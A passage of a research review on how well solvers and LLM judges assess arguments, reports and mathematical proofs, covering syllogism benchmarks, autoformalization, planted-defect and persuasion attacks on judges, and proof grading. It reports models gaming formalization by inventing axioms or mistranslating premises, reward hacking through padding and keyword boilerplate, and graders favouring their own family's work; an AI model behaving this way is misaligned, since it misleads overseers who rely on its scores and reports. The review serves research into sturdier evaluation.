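| Muhamad and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Small trained classifier | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Five-way vote | 93.4% | 3.39 | 39.12 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote, with Z3 for close calls | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.88 |
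| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Z3 alone | 74.7% | 26.28 | 17.39 |

The lookup table beat Gemini 3 Flash by only three syllogisms out of 191, although the scores make the difference look much larger. The solver mattered much more for the small model. On 500 practice examples, Qwen3 4B was right 95.8% of the time with Prover9, 84.2% when it judged the English text directly, and 79.2% when it judged its own formulas. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, where Flan-T5-large, another small model, reached 90% accuracy after training on English and 61% after training on logical formulas. Without a solver, both models did worse with formulas than with English.

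Shaikh and colleagues reached a perfect score without a solver by training a classifier on about 23,500 examples, most of them generated from the 256 forms of syllogism. This works for syllogisms because they have few forms, but a policy memo can take any form. A solver's rules would still apply to the memo if someone could translate it into formal logic.

### Translations that break or repair an argument

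Z3 did badly on its own because the models gave it bad translations. It was right about 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones. In one example, a model apparently treated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass", which reverses the meaning. A mistranslation like this usually breaks the connection between the premises and the conclusion of a valid argument, but it would create one in an invalid argument only by chance. When Z3 settled close votes, it overruled the majority 30 times and was wrong in 11 of those cases, always by rejecting a valid argument.

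Even these short sentences can have more than one translation. Kartáč and colleagues read "It is not true that any flower is a plant" as saying that some flower isn't a plant, while the answer key was based on the reading that no flower is a plant. They also found that ten of their system's 21 apparent errors on the practice examples came from wrong labels in the answer key.

A translator that corrects the author's mistakes is more dangerous for a grader. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A common cause was a small error by the student, such as leaving out an operation on a matrix, which the system silently fixed even though it was prompted to preserve the student's meaning. If Lean then accepts the repaired step,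 the student gets credit for a step that is wrong. An overall error rate would hide this problem because most steps were correct, and the system rarely misrepresented those.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for models that misuse translation to reach a particular answer. This was rare when one model translated and proved an argument in a single pass. When the researchers split the work into two stages, GPT-5 invented axioms while writing the proof, which the researchers could detect by comparing the stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and an LLM judge didn't detect the errors. Freezing the translation before the proof begins is therefore useful only if the translation is correct.

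Proofs can expose some translation errors. If a problem has exactly one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to 626 mathematics problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and flagged 1.8% of them. The true error rate could be higher, since a wrong statement may still have only one provable answer. The paper also tested weaker translators. Two LLM judges both approved 7.6% of the flagged statements from those translators, but changed their verdicts after learning that Lean had accepted two answers.

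Most memos have no single known answer to test against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a formula back into ordinary language, then use a solver to test whether the round trip preserved the meaning. If it didn't, they repair the step that failed. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that a successful round trip isn't always a reliable sign of a correct translation. A model that misreads "unless" the same way each time could produce two matching formulas that are both wrong.

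### The incident memo in formal logic

The incident memo is easy to translate. Assuming 100,000 requests in the year, its premises are

Incidents(new) = 9, Incidents(old) = 3,
Requests(new) = 90,000, Requests(old) = 10,000,

and its conclusion is LessSafe(new, old). A solver would reject the argument, because the premises don't say what makes a system less safe. It could keep all four figures and simply make the conclusion false. But it would also reject a memo that used the same figures to conclude, correctly, that the old system had the worse record. Neither memo states a rule connecting incidents to safety.

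The faulty memo becomes valid with one more premise:

∀x ∀y (Incidents(x) > Incidents(y) → LessSafe(x, y)).

This means that whichever system has more incidents is less safe. Since 9 is greater than 3, the conclusion follows, and every checker would accept the inference. But the new premise is false, and so is the conclusion. Formalizing the argument has moved the dispute from the inference to a premise, where the memo's warrant is now written out in full.

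This is useful even though the software can't tell that the premise is false. Suppose the company already accepts a rule based on rates:

∀x ∀y (Incidents(x) ÷ Requests(x) > Incidents(y) ÷ Requests(y) → LessSafe(x, y)).

The memo also assumes that two systems can't each be less safe than the other. Given these premises, the solver would report a contradiction, because the first rule makes the new system less safe and the second makes the old one less safe. The memo's author would have to give up one of the rules, and an engineer could explain which one to give up.

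### Finding the missing premises

Philosophers call an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines it formally as an argument whose stated premises don't entail its conclusion. People annotating such an argument add missing facts and conditional statements that justify the inference. The incident memo has the facts and lacks only the conditional.

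Feng and Hunter (2026) try to automate the process in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*. A language model proposes an unstated premise, other software translates the sentences into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the claim now follows. The solver can eliminate premises that don't complete the argument, but it can't distinguish a reasonable premise from a false one that also completes it, such as the memo's rule about the number of incidents.

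*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models doing legal reasoning often judged that a text supported a conclusion when a solver found that it didn't. This happened because the formulas lacked the assumptions needed to connect the text to the conclusion. The models' verdicts matched the expected answers more often than the solver's, but they relied on assumptions that the text didn't contain. Asking the models to write these assumptions down did not solve the problem. In one case, the translation added permissions and obligations that had no basis in the text, and a solver could then derive conclusions from them.

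Supporters of translation can reply that an assumption can at least be inspected once it is written down. *ReviewScore* (2025), a method for finding misinformed peer reviews, turns a reviewer's argument into a list of premises and a conclusion, including any unstated premises the argument needs. A language model then checks whether the list is complete and faithful to the reviewer's intended meaning, on the strongest sensible reading. A grader can then assess each premise separately. Applied to the memo, this method would write out the rule about incident counts as a sentence that an engineer could accept or reject.

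Translating longer texts also requires a consistent vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another as a single property of the student, and a third introduces grades. All three are defensible, but the second can't represent which exam a student passed, so it would fail if a later page depended on that detail. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists further difficulties with everyday language, including unclear references, negation, and words such as "may" and "must".

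Brunello and colleagues recommend fixing a list of vocabulary and its meanings before testing a translation. The strongest models translate well when they receive this list. But researchers have done little work on producing it automatically, and systems that reliably translate whole collections of documents are "almost entirely absent". The evidence for formal checking of ordinary arguments therefore comes mostly from single sentences and short puzzles.

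### Probability, exceptions and causes

First-order logic has no symbol for the corrected memo's "some evidence," but an author can express the uncertainty as a probability within the statement. For example, a proof checker could confirm the earlier calculation that, if the two systems were equally safe, the new one would have a record this good about 11% of the time. An expert would still have to judge whether the incidents were independent, as the calculation assumes, and whether 11% is low enough to act on.

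The rule about incident rates also has exceptions. If the company sends its riskiest requests to the old system, that system's higher incident rate is weaker evidence that it is less safe. But in standard logic, a conclusion that already follows from the premises still follows when this fact is added. The author could add "unless one system receives riskier requests" to the rule, but would then need a premise ruling that out, and another for every further exception.

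Some formal languages handle exceptions better. In answer set programming, an author can write a rule that applies unless the program finds an exception, much like Toulmin's "presumably". Adding the risky requests to the program would then remove the conclusion. Abi Akl and colleagues tested a language of this kind, but only as another notation for syllogisms, which have no exceptions. Someone would still have to think of the exception and write it down.

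Causal claims need premises about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, the earlier prediction that the old system would have 30 incidents if it handled all the requests assumes that its incident rate would stay the same with ten times as much work. Last year's incident logs cannot show whether it would. A solver could reveal that the prediction depends on this assumption, but the company would need an engineer or a trial with more traffic to find out whether it is true.

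## Do automated graders respond to logic or to presentation?

LLM judges will grade many memos and research reports until someone can reliably translate such texts into formal logic, and these judges read the same prose that might mislead a person. Their agreement with human graders doesn't show whether they respond to the logic, because a well-argued report may also be longer and tidier than a poor one. A more direct test is to change only the logic of a text, or only its presentation, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

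### Eight dimensions of a report's logic

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on their benchmark *ReportLogic*, which defines logical quality as how easily a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's reasoning. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the reports. They answered questions from existing research benchmarks and two question-and-answer sites, Zhihu in Chinese and Quora in English.

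For each of 1,572 pairs of reports, three of the 25 annotators compared the two reports on the eight dimensions below and then overall, and the majority verdict became the standard. All 25 had at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing, so they knew about arguments but not necessarily about the reports' subjects. The last two columns show how closely the annotators agreed on a sample of 200 pairs.

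| Dimension | What a good report does | Kappa, general rubric | Kappa, tailored rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Takes a clear position that answers the question | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the argument | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Keeps definitions, premises and figures compatible | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction | Explains ideas and assumptions before relying on them | 0.73 | 0.76 |
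| Local coherence | Connects neighbouring passages step by step | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidence | Supports major claims with specific, relevant evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants | States what links evidence to conclusions, and handles causes properly | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers | Limits its conclusions and considers alternatives | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The general rubric gave fixed definitions of the dimensions. For the tailored rubric, Claude 4.5 Sonnet read both reports, then wrote a question for each dimension, pointed to relevant passages and gave good and bad examples. With the general rubric alone, kappa for the overall verdict was 0.67, so that rubric accounts for most of the rise from 0.37 to 0.71 described earlier. Tailoring made no difference on warrants. The tailored rubric also directed all three annotators to the same passages, which could make them agree more without making them more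 accurate.

People agreed least about internal consistency, perhaps because contradictions can be spread across a report. One report on Chinese society divided households into nine strata. It put 1%, 10% and 45% of households in three of them, 25% in the bottom four combined, and 80 million households in another, which is 25% by the report's own totals. Each share looks plausible alone, but they add up to 106% without counting the richest stratum.

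### How closely judges matched the annotators

Zhao and colleagues compared the verdicts of 16 models or model settings with the human verdicts. They counted a judge as correct only if it chose the same winner as the annotators when shown the two reports in both orders. A judge that picked at random each time would do this on about a quarter of the pairs that had a winner. The table shows some of the results, along with those for LogicJudge, a model the researchers trained for the task.

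| Judge | Research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| o3 | 63.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 68.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |

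LogicJudge came first on all three sets, but only narrowly. On the research benchmarks, it led Qwen3-Max by a single pair. Its consistency is more impressive, since GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-5 on Zhihu but less than half as well on Quora. Turning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's "thinking" mode cut its agreement on Zhihu from 74.0% to 41.9%, but on Quora only from 70.0% to 68.0%. However, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* that reasoning models were generally better judges than other models.

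The researchers trained LogicJudge from an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, using about 29,700 labelled pairs of reports. The labels came from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from people. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models chose the same report in both presentation orders. This removes many unreliable verdicts, but a preference that all three models share, such as one for longer reports, would still enter the training data.

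### Planting a defect or changing only the surface

For the attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote altered versions of 300 reports, and two annotators screened out versions that changed more than intended. One attack added a defect in a single dimension, for example by deleting the warrant from a causal argument. The attack succeeded if the judge preferred the damaged report on that dimension or rated the two as tied.

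The other attack kept the argument and changed only its presentation. It succeeded if the judge preferred the altered report, while a tie counted as resistance. Gemini made five kinds of change:

- padding the text with paraphrases
- adding headings, numbering and signposts
- adding cautious phrases that introduced no new conditions
- listing existing statements under the label "evidence"
- spelling out existing causal claims with "because" and "therefore"

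In the incident memo, these changes might mean repeating both figures, listing them as "key evidence" and putting "therefore" before the conclusion. The memo would look more careful, but its conclusion still wouldn't follow.

The stronger judges responded to logic. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max missed far fewer planted defects than DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that did badly on nearly every dimension. But presentation also swayed judges. Extra length did so most consistently, headings and "evidence" labels did so fairly often, and cautious phrases had the least effect.

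Automated graders may be justified in rewarding some features of presentation. Headings and explicit connectives can make an argument easier to follow, which is part of what *ReportLogic* means by logical quality. Rewarding padding is harder to defend, because padding gives the reader more to check without adding anything that helps them check it.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed more deleted warrants and broken connections than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 tends to supply a missing link itself and then grade the repaired argument. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits another result. When o3 did penalise a damaged report, it mostly lowered only the score on the damaged dimension, so it didn't seem confused about what each dimension meant.

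Charitable readers supply missing warrants, which does little harm when the warrant is true and obvious. It is riskier with a report like one in the benchmark on the market for cell lysis devices, which laboratories use to break cells open. The report says that growth in the biomedical industry has increased demand, but not which laboratories need more devices or why. A judge with knowledge of the industry might come up with a good explanation and credit the report for it.

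LogicJudge resisted most of the attacks, but length influenced it too, and it often missed broken connections between sentences. Its makers suggest that repetition makes the support for a claim seem easier to trace. It was trained on verdicts that came with only brief reasons, which may not have shown where such connections fail.

### Judges prefer visible reasoning

Automated graders may also reward explicit reasoning that experts don't find useful. In the 2026 study *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, language models analysed 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Some analyses came from a single prompt, and others from a series of prompts that told the model to uncover assumptions, identify what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

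LLM judges from three families scored the structured analyses higher, by 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5, an open model. Judges from two families also chose the structured version 96.2% of the time when asked only to pick the better one, so the rubric wasn't the cause.

Four experts who didn't know how the analyses were produced were much less impressed. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The judges gave the structured version its highest marks for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the simpler version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

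The researchers conclude that LLM judges give higher scores to analyses that make implicit information explicit, whereas practitioners value learning something new. Experts already know most of what their field's documents leave unstated, so a model that spells it out can score well with an LLM judge without teaching an expert anything.

That finding concerns usefulness more than validity. An obvious warrant may bore a specialist, but someone checking whether a conclusion follows needs to see it. The incident memo relied on the rule that the system with more incidents is less safe, which might also have seemed too obvious to write down.

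Four experts are also too few to show what most experts would prefer. If 70% of experts who have a preference favoured the structured version, and they chose independently, there would still be a 22% chance that at most one out of three would choose it, as happened here. If 96% favoured it, as the judges did, the chance would be about 0.4%. The study is therefore fair evidence that experts favour the structured version less strongly than the judges do, but weak evidence that they prefer the simpler version.

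A similar gap appeared with fiction. According to *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while people did so 58.0% of the time. Three of the five judges used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so those three weren't independent. Still, LLM judges can strongly favour a reasoning model's writing even when there is no argument to grade.

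### Believable conclusions

A conclusion's content can mislead a grader as much as its presentation can. The syllogism competition measured this content effect in AI systems, and psychologists showed decades ago that it also occurs in people.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the same effect in ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table below shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, judged validity correctly when it answered immediately.

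| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model's accuracy differed by 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 points on invalid ones depending on whether the conclusion was believable, an average content effect of 34.8 points. When the model reasoned step by step first, the effect fell to 9.6 points. For Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

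The researchers then examined how the models represent validity and plausibility. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took the average activations for arguments the model labeled valid and subtracted the average for arguments it labeled invalid. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model labeled true or false.

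Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. In the two Qwen models, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions averaged between 0.48 and 0.64. As a check, the researchers also compared validity with two other yes-or-no judgments: whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

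This overlap affects the models' judgments. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's later layers often changed its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could make a model call a false statement true. Models whose two directions matched more closely also tended to have larger content effects.

To separate validity from plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations during plausibility judgments from the average during validity judgments, then added a scaled-up version of the difference to one layer. This reduced the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 points to 7.2, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 82%. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the effect, but without making the validity and plausibility directions less similar, so their overlap can't fully explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes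 from training data, since most valid arguments that people write also have true premises.

Stronger systems have since largely overcome the effect on syllogisms, and some entries in SemEval-2026 Task 11 showed none. Long reports are harder to judge because the grader must first find the inference among pages of believable claims.

### Persuasive wording in wrong solutions

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of wording, because an appeal to the grader can't make a wrong solution right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six test sets, then added one of seven kinds of appeal. The appeals included claims that an expert had validated the solution, that about 93% of people agreed with it, or that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen LLM judges, none newer than April 2025, scored the solutions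 from 0 to 5.

The appeal to the grader's earlier decisions raised scores the most. On one set of competition problems, it increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. Combining two appeals raised the scores of Qwen 2.5 14B by as much as 10.6%. Telling that model to ignore persuasion helped only with some appeals, and asking it to reason first tended to make the problem worse because it included the appeals in its reasoning.

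Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-4o are more mixed. Across the 42 combinations of an appeal and a test set, the average score it gave rose in 14, by at most 4.2%, and fell in 28. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six test sets. A judge that marks a solution down for such a claim is harder to manipulate, but its scores still depend on something other than the mathematics.

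For the four judges with detailed results, leniency towards wrong answers was a bigger problem than susceptibility to persuasion. Without any persuasive appeal, they gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5. Adding an appeal usually changed these averages by less than 0.2 points. Some partial credit is reasonable for a solution with one slip.

### Legal arguments from stronger and weaker advocates

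A good argument should be able to change a judge's mind about a hard legal dispute, though not about a wrong calculation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the judge ignores who argues better.

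Persuadability here means how far one advocate's win rate against another is from 50%. If one advocate beats another 75% of the time, the judge's persuadability for that pair is 0.25. All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. For the pair of advocates that differed most, the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of cases, depending on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 as judge, the range was 66% to 79%.

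A low persuadability score can be misleading, because a judge that decides almost at random is also barely influenced by the better advocate. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had some of the lowest persuadability scores when set to minimal reasoning, but it changed 58% of its decisions when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11%. The order has no legal significance, so these changed decisions are clearer evidence of a fault than persuadability is.

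To find out whether content or style persuaded the judges, Suttle and Lillis had model advocates argue against copies of themselves, giving only one side a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content mattered. But it won only 51% to 68% of cases, and just one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Style may explain some of the remaining differences between advocates, but they may also differ in how well they reason from the same points.

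Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the LLM judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the LLM judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.116, so their ratings are a poor standard for deciding whether the LLM judges responded to the wrong features.

In another test, each model decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when given only the new argument, and 55% of the time when the prompt also included its original decision, which made the argument read like a user's objection. Including the original decision made GPT-5.1 slightly less likely to switch. Someone who questions an automated judge's score in a chat may therefore get a new score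 because they objected, rather than because the objection was good.

### When a judge's score becomes a training target

Developers also use LLM judges to train other models on tasks that have no answer key. The model writes several responses, the judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

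score = true quality + bias + noise.

Here, bias means anything the judge rewards other than quality, such as length. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of quality.

Suppose a judge adds one point each time a report restates its conclusion. If ordinary reports do this one to three times, the bias changes the gap between any two of them by at most two points, and the judge may still agree well with experts. But training against this judge could produce a model that restates its conclusion 20 times, which would earn at least 17 more points than an ordinary report gets from restatement. Good agreement on ordinary reports is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against, because training can produce reports unlike any that the experts saw.

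Automated graders have sometimes rewarded presentation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models learned to fool graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that rewrote another model's prompt to get better scores. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations.

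The same team had adjusted its judge until it exactly matched human labels on 80% of a small set of examples, but on the full set it matched only 51.9%. People who tune a judge can overfit to their examples, just as a model can overfit to the judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking during training by having a stronger judge from a different model family score the same responses as the training judge every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A judge that always scores too high by the same amount can't produce this pattern. But if both judges reward padding, both sets of scores could rise and the check would miss the problem.

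### Making judges harder to fool

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that developers can find and reduce these weaknesses. Planted defects are especially useful for this because developers know the correct verdict in advance and don't have to rely on experts' votes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit in training, so developers can screen judges before using them.

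Better rubrics can help too. In the *ReportLogic* study, LLM judges agreed most with human annotators when they used tailored rubrics and least when they had none. This comparison is biased towards tailored rubrics, since the annotators had used them to reach their own verdicts. For training, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before a model can exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* instead randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to learn the wording of any one rubric.

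Another option is a judge that reasons before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with such judges did well when a separate "gold-standard" judge assessed them. But the gold-standard judge is also a language model, so the result can't rule out weaknesses that both judges share.

People share several of these biases, so using human graders wouldn't necessarily remove them. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) organised political debates for *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. Online raters found all nine AI debaters more persuasive than any of the 13 humans, while a formal scoring system ranked a human first. The AI debaters decided for themselves whether they had conceded, however, so the formal scores are not a neutral standard. An LLM judge is more practical to test than a human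 panel, because developers can run it on thousands of altered reports before anyone relies on it. But a model that finds one weakness in an LLM judge can exploit it in every report it writes, a risk that a varied human panel does not carry.

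## What the grading of mathematical proofs shows

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are the clearest test of whether a grader can judge an argument. A proof is meant to be strictly valid, so one false step can invalidate it. In competition problems that give the statement to be proved, every attempt ends with the same true conclusion, so graders can't use it to guess which attempts are valid. Experts also agree on most verdicts, so researchers have a firmer standard than they do for legal arguments or debate speeches.

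### Right or wrong

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models of that year wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges marked the proofs correct or incorrect. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or reached the last stage of selection for it.

Some of the problems had a short final answer, so the researchers could compare how often models reached the correct answer with how often they also gave a valid proof. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer about equally often. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Only 114 of the models' more than 1,700 incorrect attempts included a statement that the problem hadn't been solved.

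Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong about a share p of proofs, independently of the other, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p ≈ 0.05.

Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If both judges sometimes overlooked the same error, the true error rate is higher than 5%.

Dekoninck and colleagues then asked language models to judge 292 of the proofs without a reference solution. GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, and GPT-5's errors are independent of the human judges' errors, GPT-5 was right about 94% to 95% of the time, much like a single human judge. The weakest model, GPT-4.1, matched 61.4% of the labels. Rejecting every proof would have matched 64%, since only 36% of the proofs were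 correct.

Showing the models an official solution made little difference. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without it and 89.0% with it, and the largest gain for any model was 4.7 points. The strongest models of 2025 were therefore close to expert level at simply judging whether a complete proof was correct, even without the solution.

### Reliable averages and unreliable marks

Marking a proof from 0 to 7, as olympiads do, is harder than saying whether it is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, along with an automatic grader. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a reference solution and marking guidelines.

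Across 14 public models, this grader's average marks correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. The researchers still based their main results on expert marks. They found that the automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes gave low marks to correct solutions that used an unusual approach.

A high correlation between averages can hide large errors on individual proofs. Suppose a grader's marks are typically off by 2 points, in either direction at random. Averaged over 30 proofs, the error shrinks to about 2 ÷ √30 = 0.37 points. That is accurate enough to rank most models, but someone who needs to know whether one particular proof works still faces the typical 2-point error.

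In a second test by the same team, models often misgraded individual solutions. They sorted 1,000 solutions into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

### What a marking scheme adds

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a separate dataset, ProofBench, to find out which kind of help matters most. It has 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to 145 competition problems. Five experts scored the solutions from 0 to 7. Two experts scoring the same solution came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

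Each problem has a marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted from reference solutions. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 points for each of three later steps, and none for merely stating a theorem. A solution with a flawed proof of the final lemma can get at most 5 points, and one that stops after the second step can get at most 3.

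The table shows how far each model's scores were from the experts' on average, in points.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme improved every model's grading more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 overscored the worst proofs most, giving those that experts had scored from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many.

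The improvement comes partly from grading with the same schemes the experts used. When Ma and colleagues instead gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores moved further from the experts'. A grader can therefore become less accurate on this measure without getting worse at mathematics.

The best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme, then takes the median score from five runs. Its average error was 0.926 points, and it came within one point of the experts on 77.7% of solutions. When it was far off, its score was too high about as often as it was too low. It gave too much credit to solutions that followed the outline of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods even though their central claims were false. It gave too little when it penalised the same flaw twice or required justification for trivial steps.

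Models were worse at grading their own family's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own solutions by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and it slightly underscored o3's. Dekoninck and colleagues had found a similar pattern when models judged proofs as right or wrong, with o3 less accurate on its own proofs than on any other model's. A developer who uses the same model to write and check an analysis should expect the same weakness.

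### Picking the best of sixteen proofs

Graders also help choose among several attempts. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each grader then picked one proof per problem. A grader that could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect" picked proofs with an average expert score of 2.48 out of 7. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, and picking the highest-scoring proof every time would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the best possible picks.

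Even the best available proofs averaged only 4.62, so many problems had no complete proof among the 16. The choice was often between incomplete proofs, which a right-or-wrong verdict cannot rank.

The two research teams disagree about whether comparing proofs in pairs works better than scoring them. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs. Choosing by score raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, while a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Ma and colleagues found that scoring proofs with ProofGrader beat two kinds of tournament. ProofGrader's marking scheme may explain the difference, because it gave each score a fixed meaning, which a bare 0-to-7 scale doesn't do.

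### Credit for unfinished proofs

A reference solution helped models much more with marks out of seven than with right-or-wrong verdicts, where it made little difference. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because a grader only has to find a gap to reject an incomplete proof, but has to know how much work remains to decide whether it deserves 2 points or 4. That is hard to judge if the grader can't finish the proof using the author's approach.

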